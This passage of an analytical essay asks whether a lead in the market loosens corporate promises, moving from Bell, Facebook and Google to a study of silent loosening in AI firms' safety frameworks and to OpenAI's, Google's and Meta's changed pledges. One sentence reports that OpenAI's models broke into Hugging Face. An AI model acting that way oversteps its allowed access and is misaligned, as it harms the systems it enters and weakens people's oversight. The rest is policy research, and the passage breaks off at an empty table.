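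This commitment was much more specific than the warning, and Google weakened it after becoming dominant. In 2012, when Google handled about two-thirds of American searches, it turned its free product search into a service that listed only merchants who paid. Google reasoned that paying merchants would keep their price and stock information up to date. Yahoo, a smaller rival, had also sold inclusion in its results in the 2000s, so a company did not need to be dominant to do this. Google brought back free listings in 2020, when Amazon had become a strong competitor for shoppers and the pandemic had closed many shops.

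The best evidence that users could no longer hold Google to account comes from a lawsuit. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. His opinion cited a 2020 internal study that found Google would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This shows that Google was under less pressure to keep a promise about quality, but not that it made its results worse on purpose.

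The famous change to Google's code of conduct is weaker evidence. In the spring of 2018 the company removed several uses of "don't be evil" from the opening of the code but kept the phrase in the last sentence. The phrase was always too broad for anyone to check, and Google had already dominated search for more than a decade. A more immediate possible cause is that staff were protesting at the time against Google's work on a military AI project, though the company gave no public reason that would settle the matter.

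### Comparing many firms

The Bell System, Facebook and Google are a poor sample because people study them for what they became. In 2019, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Patrick Schulte compared more than 1.5 million apps in Google's app store and found that apps with more market power tended to collect more personal data, though the relationship was small. They measured data collection rather than promises, so an app that openly asked for a lot of data would count as intrusive even if it had never promised to collect less. A study of stated values would have to follow many firms' privacy policies as their market shares rose and fell.

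| Test | Bell | Facebook | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | AT&T campaigned on the broader meaning when rivals returned | Tracking for advertising came five years after Facebook took the lead | Advertising came before dominance, and paid product listings came after it |
| Direction | More generous in words | Looser | Looser |
| Comparison with firms that lacked the position | Independents also promised universal extension | Twitter made a similar change first, but respected requests not to track | Yahoo had also sold inclusion in its results |
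| Reversal when rivals appeared | Congress wrote universal service into law in 1996, after the breakup of the Bell System | None | Free product listings returned in 2020 |

Facebook best fits the view that advantage loosens commitments, though a smaller company did much the same. Bell fits it worst, because its promise was more generous when it lost its monopoly than when it started, though regulators and long-distance customers had carried much of the cost. The main difference may be who paid the companies. Regulators allowed Bell to recover the cost of serving everyone, which made a broad promise affordable and politically useful. Facebook and Google earned their money from advertisers, and their promises to users limited what they could sell.

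A company's dominance in one market also doesn't explain changes in its promises about another. Google dropped its pledge against AI weapons in 2025, and Meta became more guarded about releasing open models, but both companies had AI rivals close behind or ahead of them.

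## Which way AI safety commitments move, and whether leaders loosen more

Seven AI companies, some at the front of the field and some well behind, have published and revised safety frameworks since 2023, so we can check whether the leaders' promises loosened more than the others'. This is a slightly better test than the Bell System allows, because we can't observe what a smaller Bell System would have done with its promises. The best data come from *Silent Revision*, the September 2026 study in which Zhu followed each commitment from one version of a safety framework to the next.

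### How Zhu traced each commitment

Twelve companies had published a framework, but five had issued only one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from the other seven. This gave 710 commitments to trace, including those that appear only in the newer version of a pair.

For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer one that governs the same thing, and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A change is material if it alters at least one of the six aspects listed earlier, such as who must act or what triggers the duty. New phrasing with the same force doesn't count. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because such a list defines what the promise covers, but not if it begins with "for example".

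Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| What the company changed | What it told readers | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | Exactly that | Announced |
| Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve | That it was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
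| OpenAI replaced a commitment to outside research and government access with an optional clause on outside testing | Nothing | Silent |

Partly announced changes can go either way, so Zhu calculated two rates:

strict silence rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient silence rate = silent / all material changes

xAI never explained its revisions and therefore has no rate. The other six companies made 392 material changes, counting additions. They announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118, so

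strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

A third of all changes fall between the two rates. For these, the company named the general topic but didn't say how the promise had changed.

### Mostly looser, and vaguer about it

Across the seven companies, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 percent) loosened them. The 230 include commitments that were relocated and those that became stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Without the mixed cases, the share is 70 percent. Leaving out any single company gives a share between 67 and 78 percent.

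Companies also added 173 new commitments, so a revised framework can contain more promises than the old one even if most of the old promises became weaker. Zhu counts a promise to stop training a dangerous model the same as a promise to hold a regular meeting, so we can't tell from the totals whether a framework as a whole became more or less protective.

Companies were silent about loosening a commitment more often than about tightening one. On the strict reading, readers could not identify 70 percent of the loosened commitments from the company's account, compared with 52 percent of the tightened ones. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, because staff who had only lost track of the details should miss both kinds of change equally often. But Zhu does not conclude that the omissions were intentional. The people who write these accounts may mention additions more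 often because they are proud of them.

The difference nearly disappears on the lenient reading (33 versus 30 percent). Companies rarely hid a loosening more thoroughly than a tightening. They were more likely to mention the subject without saying which way the commitment had moved. Google, for instance, had defined one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020 to 2024 rates. It changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which removed the only number, and said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

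Longer explanations did not help much. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, including its reasons for giving up unilateral promises to pause, but readers could not identify 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict reading. One of these was the removal of a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to cover more of the changes, but the evidence is weak because there were only eight pairs of versions.

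A marked-up copy of the text shows changes more reliably than a written summary. Anthropic published one for its next revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and Zhu found all five material changes marked in it. Anthropic's written summaries of the same revision left out or were unclear about two of them. Readers of a marked-up copy still have to work out for themselves which edits matter.

### How far to trust the coding

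No human other than Zhu independently coded any of the 710 rows. A Claude model from Anthropic helped with the first pass through all of them. Zhu examined 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. The later checks also relied on Claude models, which repeated the whole exercise three times and recoded the 249 disputed rows without seeing the earlier codes. Two other versions of Claude coded a sample of 50 rows.

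The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and which way. On the sample of 50, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was above 0.9 for both questions. It was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, and Krippendorff advises against drawing even tentative conclusions below 0.667. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

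The silence rates are therefore less reliable than the counts of loosening and tightening. Zhu's review of the disputed rows lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Agreement between versions of Claude is also weaker evidence than agreement between people, because related models may make the same mistakes and Zhu wrote the rules they followed.

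There is also a conflict of interest, since Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the seven companies. Any favouritism should have made Anthropic look better, but the company had one of the highest shares of loosening.

### Leaders against followers

The comparison of leaders and followers below is a new calculation from Zhu's counts, not one Zhu made. It treats Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as leaders, because their models have been at or near the top of the field, and the other four companies as followers.

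| Company | Revisions coded | Loosened | Tightened | Share loosened | Share loosened if additions count as tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 88% | 62% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 94% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 58% | 39% |
| Leaders together | 5 | 156 | 33 | 83% | 59% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 46% | 14% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 69% | 43% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 73% | 46% |
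| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 65% | 49% |
| Followers together | 7 | 74 | 44 | 63% | 35% |

The leaders' 189 changes and the followers' 118 add up to 307, one more than Zhu's total of 306. The discrepancy comes from one of Google's revisions, for which Zhu gives 24 changes in one place and 23 in another. It is too small to affect the comparison.

When leaders changed an existing commitment, they loosened it 83 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for followers. Counting new commitments as tightening widens the gap from 20 to 24 percentage points, but this result depends heavily on Meta, which made 57 of the followers' 96 additions in a single revision. Without Meta, the share of followers' changes that loosened commitments rises from 35 to 47 percent under this count.

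New legislation does not explain the gap. Most of the followers' revisions came after California's law on AI frameworks took effect on 1 January 2026, but leaders loosened more both before and after that date. In the earlier revisions, leaders loosened 83 percent and followers 59 percent. In the later ones, the figures were 82 and 64 percent.

The result is in the direction that the advantage view predicts. It would be a mistake to read much more into it.

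### Other explanations for the gap

The 307 changes are not independent, because a company rewrites dozens of clauses at once under the same managers and for the same reasons. There are really only seven cases, one per company. Treating the changes as independent would make the probability of a gap this large arising by chance far less than one in a thousand. When each company counts equally, the leaders average 80 percent and the followers 63. Of the 35 ways to pick three companies out of seven, four, including the actual grouping, give a gap at least that wide, so the probability of such a gap by chance is about 11 percent.

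There are also large exceptions to this pattern. Google DeepMind loosened a smaller share of its commitments than every follower except Meta, and in its most recent revision it tightened ten commitments and loosened six. Naver, a South Korean company far from the front of the field, loosened 73 percent. The pattern comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the evidence for OpenAI is a single revision. For the main count, Zhu coded two of Anthropic's eight revisions, those that produced versions 2.0 and 3.0, so the results for the smaller revisions in between could be different.

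The gap nearly disappears if xAI and Meta are counted as leaders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of the frameworks, counts both among the five companies with the most capable models. With that grouping, the shares are 75 percent for the leaders and 71 percent for Microsoft and Naver.

Companies with stricter commitments also have more to loosen. A company can hardly revise a framework of firm commitments without loosening something, while a framework full of "may" and "where appropriate" has little left to weaken. Stelling and colleagues give some idea of where the companies started. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving more points for specific commitments than for discretionary ones. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent for version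 2.2, which it later replaced with version 3.0. OpenAI scored 33 percent even after loosening 30 commitments, and Naver scored 10 percent.

This explanation fits Anthropic, which loosened 56 of the 60 existing commitments it changed in version 3.0. It doesn't fit Naver, which had much less to give up but still mostly loosened its commitments. Google's and Meta's frameworks scored almost the same, at 20 and 21 percent, and both companies tightened slightly more commitments than they loosened in their next revisions. Strict starting texts probably explain part of the gap, but the pattern doesn't hold for every company.

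Leaders also reach their own danger thresholds first, so they are the first to find out what their promises require. They could loosen their commitments more simply because they get there earlier. If so, followers will probably loosen theirs too once their models catch up.

One suggestive case is xAI, which put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, according to figures from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch that Stelling and colleagues cite. The final framework, released in August, omitted those thresholds. It also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. The timing is consistent with a new capability weakening the promises that restrict it. But other companies had models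 of similar strength, so if the capability did cause the change, it did so without being exclusive. xAI gave no explanation, and it may have had other reasons.

Most importantly for the question of exclusive capabilities, the three leaders were competing closely during this period. If rivalry loosens promises, we would also expect companies competing for first place to loosen theirs most. Zhu's data can't separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of exclusive access, because they include no company that was far ahead for long enough to revise its framework without pressure from rivals.

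### Promises that followers never had to loosen

A count of revisions leaves out companies that have nothing to revise. Six of the companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, still had not done so when Stelling and colleagues wrote. A company that publishes no framework never appears among the followers in Zhu's data, so the followers there are the more conscientious ones. This probably makes leaders look worse relative to followers than they are.

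The same problem affects the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn promises to pause if a model approached a danger line. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors do. The reviewers still gave these four the highest grades for their safety frameworks, from B- for Anthropic to C- for Meta. DeepSeek got an F. It had no published framework and had never made a commitment that it could weaken.

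The reviewers also looked at companies' general statements about pausing. Around the time of the report, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. These statements all assumed that well-resourced companies in several countries would stop together under terms everyone could verify, and none of the companies offered to stop first.

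These grades depend a good deal on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalizes companies that let customers download a model and add their own controls. The finding about pause promises depends less on the graders, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

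Relative promises also make it harder to compare leaders with followers. Meta's framework required its strictest measures only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which an average model can hardly ever do. Stelling and colleagues worry that clauses like this could lower standards across the industry, since one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the rest. They also found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the leading five. One explanation they offer is that ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company doesn't expect to have to carry them out soon.

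### Did the leaders keep their word better?

Companies can also loosen a promise by ignoring it, and leaders appear to do this less. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checked them against what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

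OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Meta scored 67 percent and Apple 13, and the average was about 53. For eleven of the sixteen companies, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence on any of the three questions about protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

A score of zero on a question may mean only that the company published nothing about it. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose any of this, and there are good reasons to keep security measures private. Larger AI developers have more staff to write such documents, and several of the low scorers mostly use other companies' models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a relevant step even if the company did something else that contradicted it. The scores therefore measure how well companies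 documented their efforts as of a single date, so they can't show whether any company's conduct was getting worse.

The July version of these commitments applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company that stayed behind would have had no obligations under them. When the second group joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, so the commitments applied to every signatory rather than mainly to whoever was ahead.

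The result still counts mildly against the advantage view, because as far as outsiders could see, followers kept their promises no better than leaders. But the evidence ends before most of the revisions Zhu studied, and well before companies built the models of 2026.

### What the law requires when a company changes its mind

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but two jurisdictions now regulate how companies revise them. One is California, whose governor signed the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* in September 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law's strictest duties apply to companies that develop very large models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework, comply with it and, under the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, review it at least once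 a year. They have 30 days after a "material modification" to publish the new version and a justification, but the law does not define "material".

Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. When they update it, they must include a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

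Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision at length, or describe the changes in general terms, without telling readers which promises it weakened. Zhu would require companies to list every material change and its direction. The strict silence rate was 60 percent in the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67 percent in the five after, which gives no sign that requiring a justification is enough. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made matters worse or that it had no effect.

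California's law may also change how companies loosen their promises. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that lowers the promise first only has to publish a justification. The fine is small for a business with more than $500 million in revenue, but managers still have a reason to amend a clause before they depart from it. Some loosening that would once have happened quietly in practice may therefore appear in the published text. Companies would then be more candid, but their written commitments would look weaker even if their conduct stayed the same.

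Congress could still change these arrangements. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal proposals that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

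## When OpenAI, Google and Meta rewrote their promises

Zhu counted revisions without recording whether each company was ahead or behind when it made them. We can add that information for the best-known revisions. OpenAI is the most useful case because its position has changed. For much of the time between early 2019 and early 2024, nobody offered the public a better text model, but Google and Anthropic have since repeatedly matched or overtaken it. OpenAI should have loosened most of its promises in the first period if a lead loosens promises, and in the second if a lead protects them.

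### OpenAI's promise to share its work

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that meant to publish its research. In its tax filing for 2016, it wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

OpenAI's leaders were already less committed to openness in private. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, wrote in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, another co-founder, answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company for abandoning its mission, but left out the end of Sutskever's sentence. According to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, he went on to say that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term,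 because it helped with recruitment.

He also made a safety argument, which appears in the longer text on Internal Tech Emails. Discussing an article about AI that suddenly becomes far more powerful, he argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build the unsafe kind.

The email is strong evidence that Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, never saw openness as permanent, even when the laboratory had nothing its rivals lacked. It also gives some support to the view that promises are made for show, since people were joining OpenAI partly because of a policy he expected to end. But he tied the end of openness to the arrival of a powerful capability, so the capability could still explain when OpenAI became secretive, even if it did not change what its leaders valued.

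OpenAI told the public about part of this plan in its Charter. Clark (2018), representing the company before Congress that April, said the recently published Charter "governs" its approach to its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to keep providing public goods but warned that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI gave this warning ten months before it had a model it considered too dangerous to release.

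### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

That model was GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", and released a version about 8 percent as large instead. MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions while outside researchers studied the risks.

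OpenAI released the full model in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August but said it was following its original plan. OpenAI lifted its restriction after losing its lead in size, which is what one would expect if that lead had been the reason for the restriction. The company's explanation that it was keeping to its schedule is just as plausible.

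OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020, but in June it gave outsiders access to the model only through a commercial online service. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few people had the hardware to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the service. By then OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

OpenAI also withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023. It left the model's size, hardware and training data out of the technical report, citing both the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of such models. OpenAI was well ahead at the time, but Google had announced a rival chatbot the month before.

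OpenAI's Charter warned that safety and security concerns would reduce publishing. That warning fully covers the decision about GPT-2, which OpenAI explained by the danger of misuse. It only partly covers the next two decisions, because the warning did not mention income or competition. OpenAI came to accept more reasons for secrecy without changing the Charter's wording, which is a mild case of reinterpretation.

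OpenAI became more secretive while it led, which fits the view that having an advantage weakens an organization's commitments. But a leader needs secrecy mainly when competitors are chasing it, and followers became more secretive too. In 2023 Google, which was then trying to catch up, began holding back research papers until it had used the work in products.

OpenAI also became a little more open again once its lead had shrunk. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been on the wrong side of history on open models. In August OpenAI released the weights of two language models, the first since GPT-2. This may have been a commercial response more than a return to an old value, since neither model was OpenAI's best and people who could already download a good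 free model had less reason to pay for OpenAI's.

### Promises that changed as rivals caught up

Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules for customers banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". OpenAI removed those words in a general rewrite that it said would make the rules clearer, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. When journalists noticed, the company said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon.

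This change is hard to attribute to rivalry. Google had announced its Gemini models a month earlier, but most people still considered GPT-4 the best available model. A new customer seems a more likely reason.

The companies later competed for military contracts. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its models, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude. Competition tempted OpenAI to take the deal, but it also let the public object by switching to a good substitute.

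OpenAI's safety framework is a clearer case. In April 2025, a few weeks after Google's newest model topped several rankings, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment, and it would keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The clause very closely fits the view that rivalry loosens promises, although Anthropic had adopted a similar one six months earlier.

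A year later, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which listed five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The nearest equivalent is his expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He gave no example of what would trigger this cooperation, although the Charter had given one for its promise.

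The Charter's promise constrains OpenAI only when it is behind or about to fall behind. It could have mattered in 2018. Musk had written that February that OpenAI had little chance of becoming a counterweight to Google, and when he left he put its chance of success at zero. While OpenAI led, the promise required nothing of it. By April 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion, roughly the same as OpenAI, and Anthropic could plausibly claim to be safety-conscious. OpenAI left the promise out of its principles just as it might again have had to keep it.

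That timing supports the rivalry view, but Altman did not explain the omission. In the same statement he acknowledged that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world" and promised to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change.

### Whether the Charter still stands

OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026, two months after Altman's statement. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists use of the Charter's principles among the conditions for that state's approval.

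In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) nevertheless wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, and it named Altman's. Whether the company is still committed to stepping aside depends on which document applies. If the new principles replaced the Charter, OpenAI dropped that promise without saying so; otherwise it has only changed which promises it talks about. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company to confirm that it still held to the promise and to describe how it was preparing to carry it out.

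OpenAI now also writes more favourably about competition. In the Charter it worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that from a commercial perspective competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition can have all of these effects, so the two positions are compatible, but shifting the emphasis from the danger to the benefits makes stepping aside look unnecessary rather than reasonable.

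### Nine tax filings

OpenAI's mission statement changed on a different timetable. American nonprofits must describe their mission in their annual tax returns, and Willison notes that the tax authority can use the description to judge whether an organization still deserves its exemption. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) printed the text of all nine filings, which contain six different wordings, so OpenAI made five edits.

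| Filing for | Main edit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI drops the wish to share its plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop safe AI itself, where before it would help the world to build it |
| 2022 | AI should now "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | One sentence remains, without safety or the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

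Of the earlier filings, only those for 2022 and 2023 included the word "safely", but all of them mentioned safe AI technology in some form. Gioino incorrectly reports that every one included the word.

OpenAI said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This is partly convincing, because the sentence in the 2024 filing closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI replaced one official wording with another it had used for years. The removal of the phrase about financial return is harder to explain as a change of words. OpenAI released the filing in November 2025, a month after reorganizing so that investors could earn unlimited profits.

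Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, thinks the new wording puts profit ahead of safety and will make it harder to hold OpenAI's boards to account. Two state governments had tried to prevent that.

### What the attorneys general secured

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured. It then proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities, and Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI meant all of humanity.

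After a review of more than a year, they accepted a different plan in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, on several conditions:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
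- The company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission.

The nonprofit kept only 26 percent of the shares but retained the power to choose the directors. Gioino wrote that it had given up 74 percent of its control, but that figure describes ownership. The notice requirement covers the mission but not the Charter.

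The result was still looser than the original structure, but stricter than OpenAI's first proposal, which would by default have dropped the promise to stop and assist. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit would once have governed artificial general intelligence when OpenAI developed it, and no longer will. The Delaware Department of Justice called OpenAI "the world leader in the artificial intelligence industry" when it announced these conditions. That lead did not free the company from a duty that two officials could enforce, much as Truman's monopoly on the bomb did not end civilian custody of it while Congress and a commission defended that arrangement.

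There is some evidence that the conditions affect what OpenAI does. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. It is less clear how well a committee of part-time directors can oversee the company. *Not For Private Gain* found no public sign that the committee had staff of its own, and could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about earlier security failures before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding another independent director. Nine of the nonprofit board's eleven members still sat on the company's board.

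OpenAI has also promised less in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California can enforce, than in its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found that OpenAI committed to working with outside evaluators in the older document but said only that it "may" ask for outside input in the newer one.

Money is the simplest explanation for the restructuring. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google's ordinary corporation, OpenAI's hybrid structure, and Anthropic's public benefit corporation with a trust. It concludes that all three companies resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, because building advanced AI takes so much capital. If so, the need for investors affects leading companies and their followers alike, and an exclusive capability would matter mainly because it is expensive to obtain.

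### A decade of OpenAI's public language

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's vocabulary in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and counted how often each appeared per year. They also used software to find clusters of similar phrases, and they read the texts that mentioned ethics.

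Mentions of safety on the website rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. Mentions of risk rose from 45 to 386 over the same two years. Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8 percent, contained any form of the word "ethics", and most of those used it once. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 the researchers checked. Two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors.

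Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, which favours technical staff and sidelines questions of justice. They call this ethics-washing, the use of moral language to protect a reputation. Their figures support only part of this. The word "ethics" did not appear in the website articles before 2019 and peaked at seven mentions in 2024, so OpenAI did not abandon a vocabulary it had once used. The yearly totals also do not account for how much the company published. Some words have more than one meaning, too. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017 because AI researchers use it for the strategy that a system learns.

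OpenAI's talk of safety grew fastest in 2023, when the company was probably furthest ahead. Governments and journalists also began asking about AI's dangers that year, and the study covered no other company, so it can't separate the effect of OpenAI's lead from the effect of that attention. It does show the risk of relying on one kind of document, because OpenAI mentioned safety most often in 2024, yet its mission statement for that year no longer included it.

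### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles, in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google was probably the strongest AI research organization in the world at the time.

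Google removed both pledges on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They thought companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list of forbidden uses with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

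Google therefore made this promise when it was ahead and dropped it after OpenAI had overtaken it with the public. Both that timing and the reason Google gave fit the view that being ahead helps a company keep its commitments. But Hassabis and Manyika were writing mainly about rivalry between countries, which a company can cite even when it is far ahead of other companies.

There were at least two other causes. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to defence or intelligence customers during 2024, so Google was the last of the four to move and risked losing contracts. The employees who had won the pledge had also lost much of their influence. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. The pledge weakened as the people who could enforce it lost power, which fits Michels's account, but they lost that power without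 Google gaining any exclusive capability.

### Meta's promise of open models

Meta changed course while it was behind its competitors. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open models were the best path for the industry. He wrote that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because its business did not depend on selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, as Meta already depended on Apple's phones. In an interview that April, however, he had said that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if a model's abilities made doing so irresponsible.

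Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta then spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory and hiring researchers. On 30 July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Meta had no lead to protect and had not built the dangerous models. Zuckerberg may have been sincere about safety, since he had named it as a reason in advance. But Meta also became more cautious as it invested much more, and that money is harder to recover from a product that anyone can download. Six days later, OpenAI released its two open models. OpenAI, near the front, and Meta, well behind, had moved in opposite directions within a week, so competitive position alone can't explain how open a company is.

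### The changes by date

| Date | Change | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 | Ahead |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 only as a service | Ahead |
| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds GPT-4's technical details | Well ahead, with Google in pursuit |
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on military use | Ahead by a shrinking margin |
| February 2025 | Google removes its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Close behind |
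| April 2025 | OpenAI adds the clause about rivals' safeguards | Roughly level with Google |
| July 2025 | Meta qualifies its promise of open models | Behind |
| November 2025 | OpenAI releases the filing with its one-sentence mission | Among several leaders |
| April 2026 | OpenAI publishes principles without the promise to stop and assist | Roughly level with Anthropic |

The positions in the table are judgements, and another observer might place OpenAI differently in 2024 or 2025. None of the companies held an exclusive capability for long. OpenAI came closest, with GPT-4 in 2023.

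| Test | OpenAI's openness | OpenAI's other promises | Google's pledge | Meta's open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
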